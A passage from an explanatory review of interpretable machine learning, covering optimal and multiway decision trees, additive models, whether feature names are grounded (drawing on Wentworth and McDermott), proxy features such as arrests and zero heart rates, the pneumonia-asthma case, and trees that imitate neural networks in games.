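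*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of both features and cases. The method uses a random forest to pick 20 promising yes-or-no features and finds the best tree that uses only those. It then keeps the features in that tree, replaces the others with new candidates, and repeats the search.

Restricting the features also creates duplicates among the cases. With five yes-or-no features and two possible outcomes, there are only $2\times2^5=64$ possible records, so the records of a million patients could be merged into at most 64, each with a count. Merging duplicates doesn't change which tree is best. With the features fixed, merging alone made STreeD 8 times as fast on average and up to 121 times as fast, although it often didn't help with trees of depth two or three.

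Tu and Fan tested the full method on five datasets about loans, diabetes, card transactions and repeat offending. The datasets had 10,459 to 786,363 cases and 10 to 113 original features, which became 230 to 758 yes-or-no features. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

| Maximum depth | Median time with all features | Median time with 20 features at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
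| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | at the ten-minute limit | 18 seconds |
| 5 | no tree found | 42 seconds |
| 6 | no tree found | 95 seconds |
| 7 | no tree found | 224 seconds |

When both searches produced a tree, the two trees' accuracy on new cases differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Deeper trees fitted the training data better, but accuracy on new cases peaked at depth three for two datasets, at depth four for two others, and at depth five for the last, so going to depth six or seven didn't improve predictions for any of them.

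The shortcut weakens the guarantee. Tu and Fan can prove that a tree is the best one for its 20 features, but a tree that uses other features may be better. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (Hu, Chen and Allen, 2026) includes a method that saves time by considering fewer cut-offs, and shows that this can exclude the best tree. To interpret the word "optimal", a user therefore needs to know which features and cut-offs the search included.

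### What does a reader gain from a better search?

Under the same depth limit, optimal trees are slightly more accurate than greedy ones. Across 164 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found an average advantage of 1.1 percentage points at depth three and 1.3 at depth four. Without a depth limit, the greedy algorithm CART was about as accurate as the optimal trees of depth four, but its trees were much larger. On an electricity-price dataset with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with over a hundred.

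An auditor who has to read the whole tree would benefit greatly from this difference, but a nurse using the tree on one case at a time would hardly notice it. In the experiments on artificial data, both kinds of tree needed about the same number of questions per case. Most of the extra leaves in a greedy tree lie at the ends of long paths that few cases follow.

Optimal trees also handled additional features better. When van der Linden and colleagues raised the number of available features in their artificial data from two to eight, CART's trees contained more unnecessary questions and became less accurate, while the optimal method still classified every new case correctly. The real datasets in their main comparison also had at most eight original features, so the average advantage may be different for hospital data with hundreds.

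*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees on 79 classification datasets. GOSDT was slightly less accurate, but its trees were much smaller than the greedy trees, which could grow to depth six. GOSDT's trees took about 100 times as long to train. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if a better search lets people choose between a more accurate tree of the same size and a smaller tree of similar accuracy.

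### How do single trees compare with boosted trees?

The comparison of sixteen methods included only readable models, so it can't test Rudin's claim that readable models match complicated ones. It cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy, but that evidence concerns additive models, not trees.

Park and colleagues compared four kinds of single tree, including a new one of their own, with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The table leaves out the least accurate kind of single tree. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common class.

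| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average questions per case | Average leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 79.0% | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| CART | 82.2% | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| The new tree, with up to four branches per question | 83.2% | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| XGBoost | 86.5% | many trees | many trees |

The gap between CART and XGBoost averages about four points but varies widely. On six of the 21 datasets, at least one single tree beat XGBoost. On the electricity dataset, the best single tree reached 79% and XGBoost 91%.

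The use of balanced accuracy may have affected the ranking. Park and colleagues trained their own tree to give both classes equal weight, which suits that measure. SPLIT did especially badly on some datasets, scoring 51.5% on one about credit, hardly better than guessing. A method that minimizes total mistakes can score this low when one class is much more common.

These results support a limited version of Rudin's claim. A tree of depth four is sometimes as good as a boosted model, but not always. The test also used fixed datasets, so nobody could read a tree, notice a problem in the data and fix it, which is how the New York researchers made their largest gains. None of the comparisons in this section included tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, so they don't show how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing a tree instead.

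### Adding up one curve per feature

A boosted model is much easier to read if each of its trees has only one split. Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023), in *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*, explain that XGBoost builds 100 trees of depth three by default, and that nobody could work out the model's overall behaviour by looking at all of them.

Now suppose that three of the trees ask only about age. The first adds one point if the patient is over 40, the second adds two points if the patient is over 60, and the third adds one point if the patient is over 75. Together they give 0, 1, 3 or 4 points, so a reader can replace the three trees with a single staircase-shaped curve. Doing the same for every feature turns the whole model into

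$$f(x)=\beta+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p),$$

where each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature. This is an additive model, like a linear model with curves instead of straight lines. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version that can also include terms for pairs of features.

EBMs were the most accurate method overall in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. On the 137 regression datasets, they ranked clearly first, and greedy trees were in the lowest of three groups. This fits the earlier result that trees need enormous amounts of data to learn additive functions. On the classification datasets, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

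EBMs are more accurate, but they are readable in a different way. The paper classifies trees as simulatable and EBMs as decomposable. With 19 features, a doctor would have to read 19 curves and add up the results, while the heart-attack tree needs at most three answers. The doctor can't ignore most of the features, because every curve that isn't flat affects the total. If the model includes pairs of features, their effects are usually shown as heatmaps, and people in the earlier study of bicycle rentals got most questions about heatmaps wrong.

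### When a deeper tree makes up for a poor model

If boosted trees do better when each tree asks several questions, it is tempting to conclude that the features interact and that no additive model could do as well. Panton and colleagues show why this conclusion can be wrong. In one of their examples, the price of a gemstone depends on its colour and size:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
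| Blue | $200 | $600 |

A small red stone costs $100, a small blue one $200, a large red one $300 and a large blue one $600. An additive model adds $100 for blue and $200 for large, so it prices the large blue stone at $400 and needs an extra term for the combination to reach $600. A multiplicative model needs no extra term, because blue doubles the price and large triples it. Taking logarithms of the prices makes these effects additive, so one question per tree is enough.

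Stopping the training too soon can have the same effect. Panton and colleagues generated data in which the outcome was the sum of ten coin flips plus random noise. When the model learned slowly and training ended before it had finished learning, trees of depth three had an average error of 0.85, compared with 1.09 for trees of depth one. When each depth was given its best learning rate, trees of depth one did better, with an error of 0.79 compared with 0.82 for depth three.

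The other three causes are hidden subgroups of cases, outcomes that combine several separate processes, and missing features. When relevant features are missing, recording them can sometimes allow a simpler model, because the algorithm no longer needs complicated combinations of other features to stand in for them.

Panton and colleagues demonstrated these effects with artificial data, so their results don't show how much each one contributes to the gap on real datasets. Still, a researcher who finds that a boosted model does better should check the scale of the outcome and the training settings before giving up on a readable model.

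### Questions with more than two branches

Giving each question more than two branches can also make a shallow tree more accurate. An ordinary question about age has one cut-off and two branches, while a multiway question might divide patients into those under 40, 40 to 65, and over 65. A tree of depth four can have at most 16 leaves with two branches per question and 81 with three.

Park and colleagues designed their new tree to use such questions. It had shorter paths than CART but twice as many leaves. To isolate the effect of the extra branches, they trained versions that differed in the maximum number of branches per question. Going from two branches to three raised balanced accuracy from 82.0% to 83.3% and the number of leaves from 9.5 to 16. Allowing a fourth branch raised the number of leaves to 23 without improving accuracy.

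Multiway questions therefore don't reduce the number of leaves. They slightly shorten the path the nurse follows, but the auditor, who reads the whole tree, has more to read. On one dataset about telescope signals, the new tree averaged 77 leaves, compared with 15 for CART, and was about four points more accurate. Judging by the animal study, most readers would probably find the larger tree much harder to understand as a whole.

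### Questions with several cut-offs

A tree can need fewer leaves if its questions can have several cut-offs but still only two branches. For instance, blood potassium is dangerous when it is too low or too high. An ordinary tree needs two questions to separate the dangerous levels from the safe ones. Patients with low and high levels end up on different branches, so any further questions for patients in danger must appear twice. A single question about whether the level is outside the normal range puts all the patients in danger on the same branch.

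*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* generalises this idea. Each question in its trees uses a curve that assigns some ranges of a feature to the left branch and the rest to the right. In an artificial example with two features, an ordinary tree needs six questions and seven leaves, while a tree that uses these curves needs two questions and three leaves.

The benefit on real data was smaller. Across 26 datasets, trees with curved questions were about one percentage point more accurate than CART trees of the same depth, for depths from three to six. Adding three-way branches raised the advantage to about three points, but also allowed many more leaves. Another version uses two features in each question. On two datasets, its depth-two trees did about as well as depth-six trees from rival methods that also combine pairs of features.

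Each question now takes more effort to read. The reader has to find the case's value on a curve and see which branch that range belongs to or, for a question about two features, find a point on a two-dimensional map. In one tree about eye movements, three of the questions would each need at least three additional splits in an ordinary tree. The paper acknowledges that curved questions can be harder to interpret than ordinary ones and calls for studies with human readers.

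Counting questions or leaves would hide this cost. The objective in Upadhya and Cohen therefore includes a charge for both questions and cut-offs:

$$\text{mistakes}+\sum_{\text{questions}}\left(\lambda+\alpha\times\text{number of cut-offs}\right).$$

Their exact method can be used to compare the value of extra cut-offs with that of extra depth. The table shows average training accuracy across their 24 datasets.

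| Maximum depth | One cut-off per question | Up to three cut-offs per question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 92.3% | 92.7% |

Extra cut-offs added about half a point of accuracy at each depth, while another level added more than two. A depth-three tree with three cut-offs per question can have up to 21 cut-offs and eight leaves. An ordinary depth-four tree has at most 15 cut-offs and 16 leaves, and it was about three points more accurate. These accuracies were measured on training data, where deeper trees have an advantage that may not carry over to new cases. Still, curved questions seem to add less accuracy on average than another level does, so they are most useful when a feature is known to have an effect like potassium's.

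## Do the features mean what their names say?

A better algorithm can reduce a tree to a few questions, but a reader still has to know what the questions are about. So far, most features have had clear, accurate names, such as "age" for the patient's age and "rain" for rain. If a name is vague or wrong, a reader can follow every step of a small model and still misunderstand its answer.

### The sprinkler network without its names

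The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that Bayesian networks only seem easier to interpret than neural networks because people have given their variables helpful names. The names in the sprinkler network play no part in the calculation, so a computer would produce the same numbers if we replaced them with random strings or with the names of different things. Wentworth's example uses names related to sleep.

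| Original name | Random string | Alternative name |
|---|---|---|
| Season | G0001 | Season |
| Rain | G0002 | Room temperature |
| Sprinkler | G0003 | Exercise |
| Wet | G0004 | Sleep quality |
| Slippery | G0005 | Productivity the next day |

In the version with a cloudy sky, seeing the sprinkler on made rain less likely. If the sprinkler is labeled G0003 and rain is labeled G0002, the same result is that learning G0003 is true lowers the probability of G0002 from 0.30 to 0.075. The arithmetic is still correct, but a reader who doesn't know that G0002 means rain can't use it to decide whether to take an umbrella.

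Wentworth considers the objection that a Bayesian network is only meant to describe how variables affect one another, and that someone else has to connect those variables to real objects. He accepts this description but replies that making the connection is the whole point of interpretability. For a neural network, a typical success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to work out what a node stands for with its label, "tree", covered up. He thinks we are no better at the second task than the first.

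Philosophers call the missing connection grounding. A symbol inside a model is grounded if it reliably corresponds to what people take it to represent. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because people easily make the mistake of assuming they know what a node called "sprinkler" means, while nobody assumes this about an unlabelled neuron.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that someone has to choose the variables in a causal diagram before any causal method can start, and that the method doesn't cover that choice.

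### A warning from 1976

Wentworth calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language popular in early AI research. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same complaint in a newsletter for AI researchers in April 1976. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, his paper concentrates on three mistakes that AI researchers make, including the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes part of a program will do.

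McDermott gives the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that this researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes more of the passage, in which McDermott suggests calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it performs some part of understanding.

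A bank could test a node called "creditworthy" the same way, by hiding the name and asking people to suggest one based on how the node gets its value. They might suggest "has held the same bank account for five years".

Mitchell finds wishful names on AI tests, which are often named after the skill they are supposed to measure. A high score then looks like proof of that skill. The name of a model's output can mislead people in the same way as a feature's name.

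### Names that come from a measurement

The strongest objection to Wentworth is that many names describe data from a known source. The value of "season" can come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who doubts the name "sprinkler" can check the valve. Deleting the names leaves the calculation unchanged but loses the record of how the data was obtained.

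This objection works well for the heart-attack tree. The name "lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours" almost specifies how to obtain the number, so two nurses who follow it should get similar results.

It works less well for variables that nobody measures. Suppose an algorithm learns a network from records of coughs, fevers and headaches, and adds a hidden variable $H$ with two values to explain why the symptoms tend to occur together. If the symptoms are independent once we know $H$, the probability of a set of symptoms $x$ is

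$$P(x)=\sum_h P(h)\prod_i P(x_i\mid h).$$

A researcher might name $H$ "flu", but swapping its two values throughout leaves the sum unchanged, so the data can't determine which value means that the patient is ill. The formula also doesn't distinguish flu from any other cause of the same symptoms. *z is not the cause of x* raises the same problem for variational autoencoders, a type of neural network with hidden variables. It concludes that such a network could fit the data as closely as we like without its hidden variables meaning anything.

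Measured variables can lose their meaning too. The valve sensor may break, or the gardener may start using a hose. Many bugs in ordinary software also occur because a variable no longer represents what it is supposed to. But a variable that a person has defined can be checked against its definition, while a hidden variable created by an algorithm doesn't come with one.

The reliability of a feature's name therefore depends more on where the name came from than on the type of model. If a hospital gives the same table of measurements to a decision tree and a neural network, the names are equally reliable in both. The tree is easier to understand because it goes straight from those features to an answer, while the network computes many unnamed quantities in between.

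### What can a reader learn without the names?

A model is still partly readable without its names. A reader of the renamed sprinkler network can see that G0002 is irrelevant to predicting G0005 once G0004 is known. The reader also knows from the start that the network combines its tables by the rules of probability, even without knowing what the nodes represent. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference over some enormous set of variables, they would count it as great progress, even if they couldn't identify the variables.

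This is a real advantage, although it helps less in a network as large as the earlier grid of 400 variables.

People can also simulate a small tree without knowing what it is about. Most participants did so in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, where the features were named only with letters. But without meaningful names, they had no way to notice if a tree's answers were absurd.

The dispute is partly about what "interpretable" means. Suppose a program detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter and may classify a green lorry as a tree. The program is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it isn't interpretable as a tree detector by Wentworth's standard, because green pixels don't reliably correspond to trees.

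Both descriptions are correct. The reader knows how the program uses the feature and that the feature measures greenness, not the presence of a tree. Seeing how the program works made that mismatch easy to spot, so a simulatable model can help people check its grounding, even though being simulatable doesn't guarantee that the model is grounded.

### Five parameters or five thousand

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks Wentworth's post makes an important point but its title goes too far. In a reply, he compares a probabilistic model and a neural network that solve the same problem and both have unlabeled parameters. If the probabilistic model has 5 parameters and the neural network has 5,000, he says, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they have a trillion and a quadrillion, probably nobody can interpret either.

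The neural network has a thousand times as many parameters in both cases, but the ratio matters only when the smaller model is small enough for a person to investigate. At an hour per parameter, a person could investigate five parameters in an afternoon, but a trillion would take more than 100 million years.

Byrnes suggests that probabilistic models "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The ones people admire today typically have a handful of parameters with clear meanings. If researchers scaled them up to an AI with general, human-like abilities, he expects that they would contain billions of unlabelled nodes and connections learned from data. Such an AI would have to represent everything from how wet pavements behave to wedding customs, and nobody could label each part.

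Some researchers who work on probabilistic programs are more hopeful. They restrict their algorithms to building blocks that people already understand, so the finished model is partly understandable too. They also point out that people can work with very large models, such as software that simulates video game physics or the spread of an epidemic. But people wrote that software and named its parts. It is much less clear that an algorithm would divide the world into parts that people recognise when it learns a model of that size.

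A probabilistic model can have far fewer parameters than a neural network if people already understand the process well, or if the data are too noisy to support more detail. When thousands of features are relevant and the data are good enough to show it, a model with five parameters will leave most of them out.

### When an arrest stands for a crime

A feature with a known source can still measure something slightly different from what its name suggests. It may be a proxy, a measurement that people use in place of what they want to know. *Datasets*, a course page on machine learning, gives the example of using a bicycle magazine subscription as a sign that someone owns a bicycle. A model that relies on a proxy can be only as useful as the connection between the proxy and what it stands for.

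The three-rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. A court's records can't include offences that the authorities never heard about, so this number may be lower than the number of offences the person committed, which is what the feature's name suggests. If the records count arrests, the number also depends on whom the police arrest.

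Suppose two people have each committed ten offences. In one neighbourhood each offence leads to an arrest with probability 0.2, and in the other, where there are more police, with probability 0.4. If the arrests are independent, the chance of having more than three is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}q^k(1-q)^{10-k},$$

where $q$ is the probability of arrest for each offence. This comes to 12% in the first neighbourhood and 62% in the second. The two people behaved identically, but one is five times as likely to meet the condition in the rule.

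Heavier policing raises both a person's number of past arrests and their chance of another one. A rule that uses past arrests to predict new ones could therefore be accurate while giving a poor picture of who commits crimes. A judge could apply the rule correctly and never discover this, and testing its accuracy might not help, because the test would also count arrests. To find the problem, the judge would need to know how the police work, which is not part of the model.

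### A heart rate of zero

Proxies also appear in medical records. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied 14,199 patients with pneumonia, using 46 features. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. The researchers worked this out when they noticed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult.

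Someone who took the name literally could build a dangerous tree from these records. If the tree split patients by whether their heart rate was below 40, the few with a dangerously slow heartbeat would end up on the same branch as the 91% recorded as zero. The tree would probably rate them all as fairly low risk, and a reader might conclude that a very slow heartbeat is harmless.

Most patients also had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for these patients. They suggest that doctors usually didn't order the test for people who looked healthy. A zero therefore recorded a doctor's impression of the patient, which is useful but has little to do with urea. If the hospital started testing everyone, the feature would no longer record that impression, even though its name would be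 the same.

### Why did asthma seem to protect people from pneumonia?

The best-known example of a misleading pattern in a readable model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every patient who died received a higher risk score than every survivor.

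Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern in the data was real, though it looked like an error because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

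Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose 12% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die if they stayed at home, but only 8% die because they receive intensive care. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})=0.08,$$

but a doctor who is deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know that

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})=0.20.$$

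If the hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it could take away the treatment that made the risk look low.

The feature "asthma" did stand for asthma, but the output's name, "risk of death", was misleading. For patients with asthma, it meant the risk after the treatment they usually received. Checking what every feature stood for would not have revealed this.

### What the project did about it

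The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients, although they knew ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a neural network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

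Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with a curve for each of the 46 features and a term for each of ten feature pairs. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so readability didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison. The model still showed the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. They proposed to remove or redraw these curves if further investigation confirmed that explanation.

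Editing a curve is easy, but choosing the right replacement is harder because the data contain few asthma patients who received ordinary care. The correct height has to come from medical knowledge. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, because the model also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many of the same patients have.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects again in pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. With the other features accounted for, the odds of dying were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. A 20% reduction in the odds lowers a 10% risk of death to about 8%. The effects didn't depend on the type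 of model used.

More recent intensive care records include patients' treatments, so researchers can check the explanation against them. Creatinine is another sign of poor kidney function. In the newest dataset, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine levels and fell sharply at very high ones. Doctors' use of a machine that continuously filters the blood rose sharply at levels of 3 and 6 milligrams per decilitre. This fits the idea that the sickest patients did better because doctors treated them more aggressively. Lengerich and colleagues say that proving the cause would require studies that follow new patients.

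### Names help people notice mistakes

The asthma case shows why feature names matter even though a computer doesn't need them. People noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew something about asthma that wasn't in the data. If the rule had been "G0034 lowers the risk", nobody would have been surprised, and the hospital might have used it.

This safeguard works only when a pattern contradicts what people expect. Suppose intensive care had reduced the death rate of asthma patients from 20% to 13% instead of 8%. With other patients at 12%, the model would have learned that asthma slightly raises the risk. Doctors would probably have accepted this, although the model's estimate of those patients' risk of dying if sent home would have been about a third too low. A readable model can therefore contain errors that nobody notices because they look reasonable.

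### Who needs to understand a feature?

A name that is clear to one person may be useless to another. In *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues describe introducing models to experts in child welfare, education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In every field, confusion about the features was a major obstacle.

The child-welfare model gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. It was a linear model, one of the simplest types, but it had more than 400 features. People had designed all the features and described them in English, yet most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, not the model. Some had awkward descriptions, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but baffling. One expert, on seeing that missing birth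 dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk, responded, "I can't imagine [that] is protective".

Zytek and colleagues divide "interpretable" into several properties. A feature is readable if its description uses words the user knows, and understandable if it refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about. It is meaningful if the user has reason to believe it is related to the outcome, and predictive if it is actually correlated with the outcome.

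| Feature | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Horsepower on a standardised scale | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no | no |
| x12, an engineered feature | no | no | no | yes |

A developer who only wants accurate predictions may be happy with a feature named x12, but a mechanic who has to act on the prediction needs horsepower in its usual units. The missing birth dates are readable and understandable, but not meaningful to the people who had to use them.

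Experts also wanted to see where the numbers came from. Doctors found a patient's original heart-rate signal more useful than its average, and security analysts preferred the raw network logs to the features computed from them. The satellite experts asked for a mark on every missing value that software had filled in. A similar mark in the pneumonia records would have made the zeros harmless.

Zytek and colleagues call a feature simulatable if the user could recompute it from the raw data. This is separate from whether the user can simulate the model. "Total miles travelled per year" is simulatable, but "yearly miles travelled" isn't, because it could mean a total, an average or a trend. A user could follow a tree that splits on whether yearly miles are above 10,000 without knowing which of these the tree uses.

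One of their recommendations, combining related features into concepts that users already think about, makes this problem harder to avoid. For example, a single feature called "participation" could replace the hours a student spends watching lectures and the number of homework attempts. This can make a model much shorter. But a student who downloads the lectures and watches them offline may get a low score for participation, and a teacher who sees only the name can't tell. Until the teacher can see the formula, "participation" is open to McDermott's objection. The complexity has moved from the tree into the feature, so counting the tree's leaves no longer measures it.

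The evidence for these recommendations comes mostly from interviews and user studies within particular projects, so it doesn't show how much each property improves people's decisions, and little other research does. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition, and only one directly measured how interpretable features were in a user study.

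Checking what features measure also takes longer as a model uses more of them. If it takes an hour to find out how a hospital records one measurement, a doctor can check the three features in the heart-attack tree in a morning. At the same rate, a social worker would need ten 40-hour weeks to check 400 features. Features a model never uses don't add to this work.

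## Can simple models work on images, text and game screens?

In a photograph, the features are pixels. A pixel's brightness is a reliable measurement with an accurate name, such as "brightness at row 12, column 7", but people don't think about pictures pixel by pixel, and no single pixel corresponds to a wing or a face. A reader can therefore follow every step of a decision tree that tests pixels without being able to make sense of the tree.

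### A tree that asks about pixels

Suppose a decision tree is used to detect a vertical bar three pixels high in a 28-by-28 picture where each pixel is either bright or dark. If the bar can appear in only one place, the tree needs to test only three pixels. If the bar then moves one column to the right, those three pixels are dark and all three test results change, although a person would say it was the same bar.

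A tree needs at least one separate leaf that answers "yes" for each of the bar's $26\times28=728$ possible positions, although people recognise the shape at a glance. If two positions shared a leaf, the path to it could require brightness only in pixels that belong to both bars. A picture in which only those pixels were bright would reach the same leaf, and the tree would report a bar that wasn't there. Real objects vary in size, angle and lighting as well as position.

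Game screens are larger. The programs that play Ms. Pac-Man in *ReShap* receive four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. Many of these values matter at some point in the game, because a ghost can appear almost anywhere in the maze.

Neural networks work well on pixels, so researchers have tried to combine them with simple models. Some train a tree to match a network's outputs. Others use a network to recognise concepts that people already know, such as "black wing", and give only those concepts to a simple model.

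### Training a tree to imitate a network

A tree that imitates a network learns from the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A tree grown on real data runs short of cases as it gets deeper, because each split divides them among more leaves, but a network can label as many new cases as we like.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use this advantage as follows:

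1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data, so that the algorithm can generate new cases that roughly resemble the real ones.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, generate new cases that meet all the conditions on its path, and get the network's answer to each.
4. Find the question that would reduce the Gini impurity of those answers the most.
5. Split the leaf where this would help most, giving more weight to leaves that many cases reach. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum size.

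An older method, which Leo Breiman and Nong Shang described in 1996, generates cases from the whole population and throws away those that don't fit the path. If each of ten questions halves the cases, only one in 1,024 is kept. Bastani and colleagues generate only cases that fit the path, so even the deepest questions can be based on plenty of data. This makes the trees more stable. When they extracted ten trees from the same model with 20,000 samples, any two trees shared 67% of their questions on average, compared with 25% for the older method.

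They also proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the one the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree can still differ from the original model, because a tree with 16 leaves divides all cases into only 16 groups.

Fidelity is how closely a copy agrees with the original model, which is different from accuracy. Bastani and colleagues copied several models, including a random forest that predicted diabetes from 384 features. On real patients, the forest had an F1 score of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. About 12% of the patients had diabetes. If the rate was the same among the test patients, calling everyone high risk would have scored 0.21. A tree could therefore imitate this forest perfectly and still be of little use to a doctor.

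People could read the extracted trees fairly well. The researchers gave 46 graduate students who knew machine learning a tree with 15 questions and 16 leaves, and a shorter list of rules that copied the same forest. In one pair of questions, 65% of the students correctly identified which rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 91% correctly answered the corresponding question about the tree.

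Oddly, the tree also gave a lower risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. As with asthma and pneumonia, the physician could notice the problem because the features had familiar names. The physician would have had nothing to recognise in a tree that imitated an image network by testing pixels.

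### Trees that play games

Imitation is harder in a game because each move affects what happens next. If a tree agrees with a network on 98% of moves, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it agrees on 100 moves in a row is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. After its first mistake, the tree may face a situation that the network never got into, so the tree had no example of it to learn from.

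In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama dealt with this by letting the tree play. They recorded what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, added those answers to the training data, and trained a new tree. Their method, VIPER, also gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm. It produced a tree that could play a version of Pong, but the tree received quantities such as the ball's position, not the pixels on the screen.

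It is also possible to train a tree without a network to imitate. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes-or-no question with a smooth function,

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\phi)}},$$

where $\beta$ holds a weight for each feature, $\phi$ is the cut-off and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the division is. Every case goes partly down both branches, so the algorithm can improve all the questions together by small adjustments, as in a neural network. After training, the researchers turn the result into an ordinary tree by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each question.

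This last step can change the tree's answers. Suppose the tree tests whether $0.6\times\text{speed}+0.5\times\text{angle}$ is more than 1. Keeping only speed changes the test to whether speed is more than $1/0.6\approx1.67$. If speed and angle are both 1, the original sum is 1.1, so the answer was yes, but under the new test it is no. Still, the finished trees earned up to seven times the average reward of trees trained the usual way on batches of data. In a user study, people worked more efficiently with trees and rule lists than with a neural network, and found them more helpful.

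### Sixteen features without names

*ReShap* applies imitation to game screens. A neural network compresses the four frames into 16 numbers, then chooses a move from them. The researchers record the 16 numbers and the chosen move throughout 1,000 games, then train a tree to predict the move from the numbers. They compare trees with logistic regression on two arcade games and a spacecraft-landing simulation. PPO and DQN are two methods for training the original network.

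| Game | Training method | Tree's score, as a share of the network's | Logistic regression's score, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | almost 100% | 74% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | almost 100% | 87% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 103% | 107% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 99% | 91% |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 82% | 99% |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 46% | 198% |

The arcade scores come from the full trees, not the printed ones, which the researchers cut to a depth of three to make them legible. A third training method, A2C, produced a network that made the same move in all 173,506 recorded situations of Ms. Pac-Man. The tree that imitates this network has only one leaf and matches it exactly, but that match is no evidence that trees can copy a skilled player.

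Models that agreed with the network more often didn't always play better. On Lunar Lander with DQN, the tree agreed with the network on 78% of moves and logistic regression on 73%, yet logistic regression scored over four times as much. A few wrong moves at a critical moment can crash the lander, while many other disagreements do no harm.

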